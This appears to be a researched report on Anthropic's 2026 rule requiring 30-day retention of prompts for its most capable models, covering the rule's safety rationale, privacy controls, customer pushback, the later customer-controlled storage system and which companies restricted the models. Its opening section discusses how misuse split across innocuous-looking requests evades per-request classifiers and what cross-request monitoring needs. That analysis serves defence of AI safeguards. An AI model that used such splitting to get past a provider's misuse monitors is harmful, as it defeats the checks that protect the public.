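An attacker and an honest programmer can send the same request for the same function, and the harm arises only when the attacker combines the answers on a private computer. Stored text doesn't record that step, however much of it a provider keeps. A hypothetical monitor that knew which answers would reach the same attacker stopped every attack without blocking any honest requests. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need a reliable way to link identities, a way to make new identities expensive, or control over how people use the answers.

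This limit matters less for a bank than for anonymous users, because the bank's requests all arrive under one contract and the provider can easily group them. Cross-request monitoring therefore works best on the customers that object to it most, who are also among the least likely to be attackers. An attack could still come through a bank's account if someone stole its key, and the provider would group the thief's requests with the bank's own.

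### How much a provider needs to keep

The research does not support storing everything. The 2025 method needs at most 30 prompts per user, and the 2026 monitor keeps summaries of its groups and a store of suspicious examples. Anthropic's first example of an attack that shows only across requests is someone sending hundreds of versions of a refused prompt, hoping that one will work. A provider could catch that person by counting refusals.

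However, a provider that keeps only what its classifier flags will lose whatever the classifier misses, and classifiers do badly on divided tasks. A provider using a classifier with an AUC of 0.60 would discard many of the pieces that matter. Full storage also lets a provider search old traffic again after learning of a new kind of attack. Only the providers could measure how large these advantages are compared with a smaller store.

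Anthropic does not say whether the accounts in any of the three known cases had zero retention. Most probably didn't, since zero retention requires approval and applying would be risky for a criminal with a false identity. If so, Anthropic found these people using logs it was already entitled to keep, and the cases show that logs can help detect misuse but not how much misuse goes unnoticed without them. The absence of known cases among zero-retention customers is also weak evidence that they don't misuse the models, because a provider that stores nothing would struggle to find such cases.

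Apart from one case of copying, the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. The exception was Zhipu, a Chinese developer that tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up. Anthropic attributes this to Fable's stronger cyber safeguards and doesn't mention retention. It can still reasonably argue that a more capable model would make the next such case worse.

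Anthropic says only that data must stay "for a meaningful period", and does not explain why it chose 30 days over 10 or 90. Among its cases, the extortion spree, the activist's campaign and the three weeks on a stolen key would all roughly fit within a month, but the Alibaba campaign, which Anthropic measured from May to July 2026, would not.

How long a provider needs to store data depends on how fast the misuse happens. An agent that sends two requests a second reaches the 200 requests in the illustration in under two minutes. A person who sends seven a day takes about 29 days, and one who sends two a day takes more than three months. A month of storage is therefore far more than the provider needs to notice machine-speed attacks like the espionage case, but too little to notice the person who sends two requests a day.

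Khilar gives a formula for the average time that the best possible test needs:

weeks needed ≈ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the false-alarm rate the provider accepts, and D measures how much evidence an average week of the campaign supplies. If α is 1 per cent, the numerator is 4.6. Thirty days (about 4.3 weeks) is then enough on average only if D is at least about 1.1. If the attackers behave so much like ordinary users that D falls to 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. But this kind of test adds up a score from week to week, and the provider can keep the score after deleting the text, so watching for longer doesn't automatically require storing what customers wrote for longer.

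## What did Anthropic's 30-day retention rule require, and why was it changed?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) for every other Claude model. Twelve weeks later it offered some of those customers an exemption, and several news outlets wrongly reported that it had dropped the rule. Anthropic changed who can avoid the rule and where the stored text may be kept, but the rule remains, and Anthropic has since applied it to four more models.

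### The models and customers it covered

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology, and is on general sale. Only partners that Anthropic approves can use Mythos. Anthropic called both "Mythos-class" and said the rule would also apply to later models of similar ability, which it would designate as covered models.

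Anthropic required every prompt and response to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Most customers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored chats from personal accounts and from the chat windows of its Enterprise plan. The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR) in a workspace on Anthropic's developer platform, in Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, or on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

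The rule overrode earlier zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, as the analyst firm Forrester wrote the day after the launch in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, but only for the new models. A bank that stayed with Claude Opus kept its agreement but lost access to the strongest model. Anthropic's servers reject requests for Fable from organisations with ZDR switched on, as Lutkus (2026) notes in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. Organisations therefore can't often have used Fable in the mistaken belief that Anthropic kept nothing, although Lutkus warns that many did.

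Where the text was stored depended on the platform. Anthropic held it for customers of its own API and of Claude Platform on AWS, and presumably for Foundry customers, since it is the data processor there. For Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic promised on its help page that the data would stay in the customer's cloud environment. But AWS told customers in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that their data would leave AWS's security boundary once they opted in. AWS now states that it doesn't share the stored content with Anthropic, so the arrangement probably changed after the launch. In June, Anthropic wrote that Bedrock data stays "in your AWS environment", but it later changed this to "in AWS", which is more accurate because AWS held the data, not the customer.

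### Who could read the stored text

In June, Anthropic said its employees could read a stored conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using tools that prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading anything. A log recorded every access, and reviewers could not alter it or switch it off. The system automatically deleted each conversation after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

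Anthropic later rewrote this help page, after the next covered models came out. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* keeps the 30 days and the access log but is looser on several other points:

| | June 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| When a person may read the text | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for "potential harm" |
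| Limits on reviewers' tools | No copying, exporting or downloading | Not mentioned |
| What extends the 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated flag or a legal duty |
| Link to the technical white paper | Yes | No |

The most important change is to what can extend storage beyond 30 days. Someone presumably has to decide to open an investigation, but a classifier can flag a session without human involvement, and Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. A false alarm could therefore extend storage from one month to 24. Anthropic may only have been correcting the page to match its existing practice, since its two-year limit for flagged content is older than the rule. A customer that approved Fable based on the June wording would still want to read the new version. Anthropic also describes the period as "at least 30 days" on its page about covered models.

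In June, Anthropic referred customers to the white paper *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review* for the privacy controls and the threat model, which lists the attacks on the stored data that the controls are supposed to stop. Anthropic published the paper on its Trust Center, a website that holds its security documents.

Lutkus, a lawyer who works on data breaches, noted that Anthropic said in its launch material that it had "instituted" logging of human access. Compliance officers could reasonably ask whether anyone logged such access before. But the logging may have been new because Anthropic had not previously held this data.

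A log that only the provider can see is little use to a customer that doubts the provider, so Anthropic also offered "eligible" organisations audit logs showing when its staff had opened their data, and customer-managed encryption keys. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer creates a key in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic uses that key to encrypt the customer's data. The customer's cloud provider records every operation Anthropic performs with the key, so a bank would have evidence that doesn't come from Anthropic. But Anthropic can still read the text as long as the bank keeps the key active.

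Anthropic also promised not to use the data for anything unrelated to safety, including training its models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. That promise doesn't clearly rule out training safety classifiers, because that is a safety purpose. Pogorelec reports that under the replacement system Anthropic opened in November, customers' content may not be used to train models or classifiers.

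### What an administrator had to change

On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator picks a workspace, selects 30-day retention and accepts terms in a dialog box. Anthropic says the default workspace always follows the organisation-wide setting, so a bank that wants to confine storage to one team has to use another workspace.

Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention in any workspace where covered models are accessible. If the bank's analysts switch retention on to try Fable, the prompts they send to Opus from the same workspace are apparently no longer covered by zero data retention either. The safest arrangement is a separate workspace that the bank uses only for Fable.

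Foundry customers with ZDR had to create a second Azure subscription, because Anthropic sets retention per subscription. For Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, Anthropic was adding a control for the account's primary owner, and it offered to set up a separate test organisation for customers who didn't want to change their main one.

Programmers at a company with ZDR might not have noticed that they lacked access to Fable 5. Lutkus points out that Claude Code's "best" shortcut selects Fable 5 where it is available and Opus where it isn't.

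### From the June launch to the November beta

Customers had only three days to react before both models became unavailable. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged.

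Most of the argument therefore took place in July and August, when some large companies restricted internal use of the models and the heads of Palantir and Microsoft complained publicly about what AI labs learn from their customers. In a mid-August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but it still called retention essential.

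A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, declined to follow. It previewed its monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, as a way to keep zero retention for its most advanced models.

The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning a change of its own. An unnamed source also told Reuters that business customers would still have to retain data for 30 days but could keep it on their own cloud infrastructure. The source said that work on the plan had been under way for months and that Anthropic was developing it with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, then confirmed the plan on X, writing, "Your data sits in infrastructure you own and control", as quoted in The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code,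 also confirmed it, according to it-daily's *Response to customer criticism*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the system on CNBC the following week.

Anthropic made the formal announcement on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), stored text goes to a cloud account that the customer controls, Anthropic's automated systems search it for misuse, and the customer's own staff review anything those systems flag. EFS wasn't ready yet, so Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from later in the autumn and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until then.

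This temporary ZDR covers the Fable models but not Mythos. Customers may use it only for their own internal business applications, so the bank's analysts could use it to review loans, but a software company couldn't automatically pass it on to the firms that buy its product. Some companies with products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers if they agree terms with Anthropic. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts the organisations that qualify, though others can ask to be considered. Real-time classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse. Anthropic says the arrangement will last for a limited time but has given no end date.

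Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It designated both as covered models the same day and added Fable 5.2 to the temporary ZDR offer, so the rule did not change with the new version.

*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November. The beta is available on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet on Foundry. Anthropic now calls its older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" in its documentation, which suggests that it expects customers to move to EFS.

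### Who is still under the rule

The rule remains the default for every covered model. In early December 2026 a customer's terms for Fable 5.2 depended on which of these groups it belonged to:

| Customer | What happens to its prompts and responses |
|---|---|
| Personal account | Anthropic stores them under its consumer terms |
| Business that never had ZDR | Anthropic or the cloud provider stores them for 30 days |
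| Business with Legacy ZDR and no exemption | It can't use the model until it accepts 30-day retention |
| Business with temporary ZDR | Neither stores them, apart from flagged sessions and material the law requires them to keep |
| Business enrolled in EFS | They go to storage that the customer controls |

PYMNTS reported in September that the June rule would continue for "non-enterprise subscribers". It also still applies to businesses that don't qualify for the new arrangements. On its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic asks organisations for details to confirm their eligibility and warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

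Approved partners with access to Mythos can't use temporary ZDR. Anthropic lists Mythos among the models that eligible organisations can use under EFS, so these partners have to either enrol in EFS or accept 30-day retention.

Customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, as The Stack explained in its September report. But CX Today wrote that Anthropic had dropped the requirement, and The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) said the company had scrapped it. The same newsletter's joke that the data had "just moved rooms" is closer to the truth than either headline.

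### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic says it changed the rule in response to customer feedback. In its September announcement, it wrote that businesses generally understood the security value of stored data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that required data retention. If another company held their sensitive data, they had to notify all their customers and amend contracts. They also wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, already cleared to see legal or medical material. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative.

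There is good evidence that the consultation took place. Anthropic lists a quarter of the Fortune 100 among those consulted, along with every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped set the requirements. Help Net Security quotes one of those chiefs, Munish Kumar Sharma of Wells Fargo, saying that the bank helped shape the design. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so their enthusiasm proves little, but banks of this size are unlikely to let a supplier falsely claim that they were involved.

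The consultation explains the design much better than it explains the decision to have one. Customers could have told Anthropic before June that they couldn't accept stored copies, but the announcement doesn't explain why the company introduced the rule before consulting them.

Several reporters pointed to competition. The Stack noted that confirmation of Anthropic's plan came the day after OpenAI detailed similar technology, and it-daily set the plan against the contest for business customers. OpenAI's preview can't have prompted the project if Reuters's source is right that the work had gone on for months. In that case, Anthropic must have started looking for an alternative soon after the launch, or even before it, because the rule was ten weeks old on 20 August. The preview may well have affected when the news came out, since a company with a half-finished system has a good reason to disclose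 it when a rival has just announced one.

Anthropic's August risk report shows that the company was worried about competition before OpenAI said anything. Anthropic named the danger to its business while it was still defending the rule, so the report is better evidence of commercial pressure than anything journalists inferred from the dates.

Lost sales are harder to measure. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, but neither outlet estimates how much revenue the rule lost. Any estimate would have to separate the effect of retention from the effects of complaints about price and the 19 days when nobody could buy Fable 5. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* treats price and retention as the two problems the September release addressed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases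 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic kept Fable's base price but cut by 75 per cent the charge for reusing text the model had already processed. If sales rose in the autumn, either change could have been the cause. At least some business was at stake, because one customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement said the new safeguards let it use AI in regulated parts of the firm where it couldn't before.

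The planned share offering is the explanation with the least evidence. PYMNTS mentions the offering as background. The Business Index puts it in the headline and suggests that investors may be watching whether large companies trust Anthropic. Neither cites a document or a person at Anthropic connecting the offering to the rule change. A company about to sell shares has an extra reason to avoid a public quarrel with the largest American banks, but it would want to keep them as customers even without an offering.

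Temporary ZDR fits Anthropic's safety argument much less well than EFS, which continues to monitor stored text and only moves it elsewhere. Within weeks of calling retention essential, Anthropic gave it up for selected customers, and EFS took another 12 weeks to reach beta. Anthropic had justified the rule partly by the risk of thieves stealing business customers' credentials, and checking customers doesn't address that risk. It could argue that the exempted customers themselves are unlikely attackers, since it checked them individually and limited them to internal use. Anthropic most likely accepted the risk of credential theft because it feared losing these customers before EFS was ready.

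## Which organisations have restricted which models?

Microsoft, Nvidia and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton are among the companies that reportedly limited their staff's use of Claude Fable after Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention in June 2026. In the reported cases, a company typically ruled out one model or one kind of work and kept using Claude for the rest. The evidence is thin, since most of it comes from unnamed people who spoke to two news organisations. By June 2026, companies had been banning AI tools for three years, often for reasons other than data retention.

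### The bans of 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks, weeks after its engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. The accidental leak prompted the ban, but a memo obtained by Bloomberg also warned staff that data sent to these services is stored on outside servers, where it is hard to retrieve or delete.

JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. Press reports described this as part of the bank's normal controls on outside software, not a response to an incident. Bloomberg reported similar limits at Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo. OpenAI did not sell an enterprise version of ChatGPT until August 2023, so these banks were restricting a consumer product that came without a negotiated contract.

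| Date | Organisation | What it restricted | Main reason | Later change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | JPMorgan Chase | Staff use of ChatGPT | Controls on outside software | Gave staff an assistant running on OpenAI's models in 2024 | Unnamed source |
| Feb 2023 | Verizon | ChatGPT on company systems | Losing control of customer data and code | Not known | Own statement |
| May 2023 | Samsung | Generative AI on company devices and networks | Leaked code; storage on outside servers | Announced as temporary | Internal memo |
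| May 2023 | Apple | ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot for some staff | Leaks of confidential data | Not known | Internal document |
| May 2023 | South Metropolitan Health Service, Perth | ChatGPT for medical notes | No assurance of patient confidentiality | Not known | Chief executive's email |
| Sept 2023 | US Space Force | Web-based generative AI on government systems | Data security | Announced as a pause | Memo, which a spokesperson confirmed |
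| Mar 2024 | US House of Representatives | Microsoft Copilot for staff | Leaks to unapproved cloud services | Began offering Copilot to staff in 2025 | Internal notice |
| Feb 2025 | Australian government | DeepSeek on government devices | Security risk | Not known | Public direction |
| Feb 2025 | Hill Dickinson, a British law firm | General access to ChatGPT and other AI tools | Use outside the firm's policy | Staff could apply for access | Internal email and own statement |
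| May 2025 | Microsoft | DeepSeek's app for staff | Storage in China; propaganda | Not known | Company president at a Senate hearing |

These older cases are better documented than the recent ones because many of the organisations put their reasons in writing. There is also better evidence of how common restrictions were. In a survey that the network firm Cisco published in January 2024, 27 per cent of 2,600 privacy and security professionals said their organisation had banned generative AI, at least for the time being. Cisco sells security products, and the survey didn't ask about any one provider's terms. Even so, it was ordinary for a large company to have a temporary ban at that time.

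JPMorgan and the House both returned to using AI once they had an approved product, which suggests that they objected more to unmanaged use than to AI itself. By 2026, a company that limited Fable usually already had a business contract with Anthropic and objected to something in the terms.

### Microsoft in June 2026

The first report about Fable 5, The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, appeared the day after the model's launch. It cites unnamed sources who said that the model was missing from the options in Microsoft employees' internal version of GitHub Copilot. Microsoft had already released Fable 5 to customers through Foundry and the public version of Copilot. Reuters, relying on The Verge's report, wrote that Microsoft had told employees its lawyers were evaluating the retention requirement. The concern was about customer data and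 confidential information. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that the company pointed staff to its own alternatives.

Every other Claude model stayed available inside Microsoft because those models ran under zero data retention. They came from the same supplier, in the same country, with the same promise not to train on Microsoft's data. Fable 5 cost more, but Microsoft reportedly told staff that it restricted the model because of the 30-day log. This makes it the clearest case of a restriction based on retention, although the sources are anonymous.

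The restriction made little practical difference at first, because two days after the report the US government's order forced Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone until 1 July. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* calls the ban temporary, but it is unclear whether Microsoft's lawyers ever approved the model.

Microsoft's ban was probably not marketing, even though Microsoft sells competing models and its chief executive was warning companies a month later about what AI labs learn from them. Microsoft didn't announce the ban, and the leak was embarrassing because Microsoft was selling the same model to others.

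### The September report

Most of the other cases trace back to one article, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*, published on 14 September 2026. News agencies, trade sites and Chinese financial media summarised it within two days, but these summaries are not independent confirmation. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) notes that the article cited people familiar with the matter, and that Palantir, Nvidia, Booz Allen, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about it.

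Li Jia (李佳) gives a particularly detailed summary, in Chinese, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温* ("Worries over AI data privacy heat up") on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The table below combines these accounts with two 2026 cases unrelated to retention.

| Reported in 2026 | Organisation | What it restricted | Reason given | Later change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Microsoft | Staff use of Fable 5 | Retention | Not known | Unnamed sources |
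| Mid-2026 | A large Dutch bank | Claude through Microsoft Foundry | No processing confined to the EU | Not known | One practitioner's comment on social media |
| 14 Sept | Nvidia | Fable for sensitive work | Retention | Not known | Press report; a named executive on the principle |
| 14 Sept | Palantir | Fable for customers of its software | Retention, and promises that Anthropic could withdraw | Still works with Anthropic | Unnamed source; a named executive on the relationship |
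| 14 Sept | Booz Allen Hamilton | Fable for work on proprietary cybersecurity software | Retention | Not known | Press report |
| 14 Sept | A large US utility | Tests of Fable for core power infrastructure | No irrevocable zero retention | Not known | Press report that doesn't name the company |
| 14 Sept | Novo Nordisk | Proprietary data in Claude | Not known | Research partnership with Anthropic two days later | Press report; own statement on the partnership |
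| October | US Department of War (the Pentagon) | Anthropic's AI | Dispute over military uses | Replacement complete, according to Palantir | Named Palantir executive |

**Nvidia** allows Fable for less sensitive tasks, such as work on open-source software, but uses its own Nemotron models for core business such as monitoring its supply chain, Li writes. Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice-president for enterprise AI, said that Nvidia thinks zero retention should be on by default. The summaries quote no other executive at a restricting company on retention itself. His comment supports retention as the motive, but it doesn't independently confirm which tasks Nvidia restricts. Nvidia also has an interest in promoting Nemotron. The restriction is still plausible, because a chipmaker would be unlikely to want its supply-chain data on another company's servers.

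**Booz Allen**, which does much of its work for the US government, barred employees from using Fable on proprietary cybersecurity software. *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Booz Allen and Nvidia both tied their limits directly to the retention rule. Classifiers are especially likely to flag security work, and Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. Booz Allen might therefore have had to plan for retention of much more than 30 days, although no summary gives this as its reason for the restriction.

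**The utility** gave up on testing Fable for core power infrastructure because Anthropic would not make an irrevocable promise of zero retention. It still uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. Nobody can check this case without knowing which company it is, but organisations usually do sort their data this way, accepting terms for uses such as payroll that they would reject for critical systems such as the grid.

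The same coverage mentions two more companies that don't belong in the table. Tom's Hardware says the telecoms firm C Spire has agreements with the labs, which isn't evidence of a restriction. The weapons maker Northrop Grumman has long run open-source models on servers with no internet connection, so the June rule didn't cause that choice.

### Palantir's demand for a promise that lasts

Other organisations reach AI models through Palantir's software, so when Palantir declines to offer a model, none of those customers can use it through Palantir. Palantir is also the best-documented case of a software vendor that held Fable back because of the rule.

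The accounts disagree about what had happened between Palantir and Anthropic:

- Li writes that Palantir had negotiated for an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention on all models, and stopped offering Fable to its customers after the June rule.
- Reuters says that Palantir pressed for the guarantee before it would make Anthropic's models available, and doesn't say whether it got one.
- The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型* (TMTPost) says that Palantir had already persuaded Anthropic to promise this.

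These versions could all be partly true. Anthropic may have agreed to zero retention before June, and the new rule may then have overridden that agreement for Fable, as it did for other customers. That would explain why Palantir cared so much about the word "irrevocable". But this is a guess, and the third version may be a mistranslation. Li and Reuters agree on the demand itself.

Anthropic's 1 September offer of temporary zero retention did not meet that demand. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, and by default it covers only a customer's internal use, but Palantir wants to supply the model to others.

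Palantir got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under zero retention, according to Li. OpenAI's standard terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a model with written notice. Unless Palantir negotiated that clause away, it accepted a weaker promise from OpenAI than it was demanding from Anthropic. No one has reported OpenAI using the clause against Palantir, whereas Anthropic had just overridden its customers' agreements, so Palantir's trust in each company may explain the difference better than the wording of the contracts.

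Palantir did not stop working with Anthropic either. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, told the newsletter Stratechery in late October, "We still work with Anthropic, we work with both frontier labs" (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). His on-the-record statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts, but Palantir could still have restricted Fable alone. Palantir also profits from the dispute. It gives customers a guide to negotiating zero-retention terms with AI suppliers, and Sankar said it had put a lot of work into letting them swap one model for another.

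### Novo Nordisk's change within two days

The September article also reported that Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, let staff use Claude for public and general material but forbade them to enter proprietary data. On 16 September the company announced a research partnership with Anthropic. In *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026), Novo Nordisk said it would use Anthropic's models and Claude Science, a product for researchers, in drug discovery and agentic software engineering, and that it planned to start by testing Claude Science on specific research workflows.

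Serious drug discovery is hard to do with public data alone, so either Novo was about to drop the restriction when journalists heard of it, or the restriction applied to ordinary staff accounts and the partnership has its own terms. The announcement doesn't make clear which. In both cases, anyone who read only the September coverage would think Novo was backing away from Anthropic when it was about to do the opposite.

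The retention rule also doesn't explain Novo's reported ban well, because the ban covered proprietary data in Claude generally, including models the rule didn't apply to. PYMNTS lists Novo with the others but connects only Nvidia's and Booz Allen's limits to retention.

### Telling retention apart from other causes

The Microsoft and Novo cases suggest a rough test for whether data retention is behind a restriction. If an organisation accepts a provider's other models under zero retention and refuses only the one that requires logging, retention is probably the cause. If it keeps confidential data away from all of the provider's models, it must either be worried about something else or have no zero-retention agreement.

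**Training** is the hardest cause to separate from retention, because the same companies complain about both. The Information opened its article with the fear that labs learn from customers' intellectual property, which it called "paranoia". OpenAI faced this suspicion even though it was offering zero retention. Reuters mentions claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a maths problem. Li reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including the one it applied to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Metadata contains much less information than the text of prompts, but companies feared that it might still include records of how their employees work.

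Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the security consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that the business risk of any such data ending up in training was "unacceptable". A client that follows that advice would want to limit what it sends to the labs, whatever they say about storage.

**Jurisdiction** explains the restrictions on DeepSeek. The Chinese company's app stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave this as a reason for not letting employees use the app, but Microsoft hosted DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud for customers. The objection was therefore to the service and whoever runs it, so a government that bans the app hasn't necessarily banned the model. Palantir doesn't use DeepSeek itself but lets commercial customers choose it, according to Constantin, who doesn't give Palantir's reason.

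The Dutch bank that refuses Claude through Foundry is a similar but milder case, because zero retention wouldn't change where the data is processed.

**The Pentagon** stopped using Anthropic's AI because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept limits. In October 2026, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said of Anthropic's AI, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software through which the Pentagon used Claude, so Sankar was in a position to know, but he also had every reason to describe the switch as painless. The dispute was unrelated to data retention, and because it led to by far the largest public-sector restriction on an American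 model, including it in a count of retention disputes would badly distort the total.

**Security incidents** led to Samsung's ban. Forlini writes that a series of "rogue AI" incidents in 2026 made companies more afraid that models would collect or publish their data without permission. None of the companies in the 2026 table reportedly gave this reason. Cost doesn't appear in the table either, since a company that finds a model too expensive can use it less without issuing a memo.

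### The missing banks, law firms and hospitals

The 2026 table includes only one bank, the Dutch one, and no law firms or hospitals, even though Anthropic said that regulated businesses in particular found the retention rule hard to accept. Other regulated businesses may have had nothing to announce. An organisation with zero retention can refuse Fable by leaving a setting unchanged, without an executive signing a ban or employees receiving a memo that could leak.

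Microsoft also requires each customer's administrators to opt in before staff can use Fable 5 in its office software. If a hospital's administrator never opts in, none of the staff can use the model there, even though no list of bans would include the hospital.

The public cases are therefore a poor sample. They over-represent technology companies, which journalists follow closely and which have their own models or software to sell. Unreported refusals probably far outnumbered reported ones.

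### How much did the rule reduce use of Fable?

A consultant who advises companies on adopting AI told Forlini that many had an "almost allergic reaction" to the retention rule, and that industry at large "totally rejected it". He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, and that relationship makes his criticism slightly more credible. But he can't be right about industry at large, because most businesses had no zero-retention agreement to lose, so the rule changed little for them.

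Spending data offers something firmer. Ramp, a company that provides corporate payment cards, estimates the adoption of AI models from the bills of 70,000 businesses. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, published its breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models for July:

| Model | Share of spending, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.0% |
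| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (released 24 July) | 3.5% |
| Four other Claude models | 4.7% |

These shares add up to 63 per cent, so the total must include spending not assigned to any listed model. Fable 5 accounts for 12.7 per cent (8.0 / 63.0) of spending on the listed models. A headline on the site that carried Li's article gave its share as 11 per cent of companies' spending two months after the launch. By any of these measures, Anthropic's strongest generally available model received roughly a tenth of the spending.

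Willison thinks the figures support the idea that price held Fable back. At launch it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Ramp's data is also poorly suited to showing an effect of retention, because many of its customers are small or medium-sized companies, which are less likely to have negotiated zero retention. A large bank that buys Claude through Amazon may appear only as a cloud customer, if it appears at all.

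Opus 5 overtook Fable in business spending within weeks of its release, according to Ramp's figures in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5, better at many tasks and free of data retention. Customers could have switched for any of these reasons, so the spending figures don't show how many did so because of data retention.

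A simple model shows why Fable's share of spending can't reveal the effect of the rule. Suppose that without the rule every customer would put a fraction f of its Claude spending into Fable, and that customers who account for a fraction z of all spending refuse the model because of retention. Then, roughly,

observed share = f × (1 − z)

| Spending by customers who refuse (z) | Share Fable would have had without the rule (f) | Observed share |
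|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 8% |

All three rows fit the July figure equally well. In the first, retention did not reduce Fable's sales, and in the last it halved them. Choosing between the rows requires knowing z, which only Anthropic and the cloud companies can work out.

Anthropic would lose less revenue than the drop in Fable sales, because most customers who refuse can stay with Opus. In the middle row, Fable sales to these customers would have made up 2 per cent of all Claude spending. If they do the same work with Opus at half the cost, Anthropic loses about 1 per cent of its Claude revenue. The loss is larger if they switch entirely to OpenAI, or if a vendor like Palantir leaves and takes its customers with it.

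### Why slower revenue growth proves little

Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June 2026, the month the rule began. The Financial Times article attributes this largely to the US government's limits on Fable's release. Fable was on sale for only about three days that month, so for most of June the retention rule could not have deterred customers from buying it. Growth rebounded over the summer, while the rule was still fully in force and no exemption was available until September. If the rule had been the main thing that held back revenue, that recovery should have been hard.

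Price competition also increased in the same weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July at a price well below Fable 5's, and by late August its annualised revenue had risen 35 per cent since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion. Some of that revenue surely came from companies that wanted a good model for less, and some may have come from companies that disliked Anthropic's log, but the total doesn't show how much came from each.

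Anthropic could come close to measuring the effect. It has granted temporary zero retention customer by customer, so it could compare how each customer's spending on Fable changed after its exemption with how spending changed among similar customers still waiting for one. Both groups would face the same prices and rival models in any given week. Anthropic might have first exempted the customers keenest to buy, which would exaggerate the effect, but the comparison would still be far more informative than anything outsiders have.

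## What do organisations use when the terms rule a model out?

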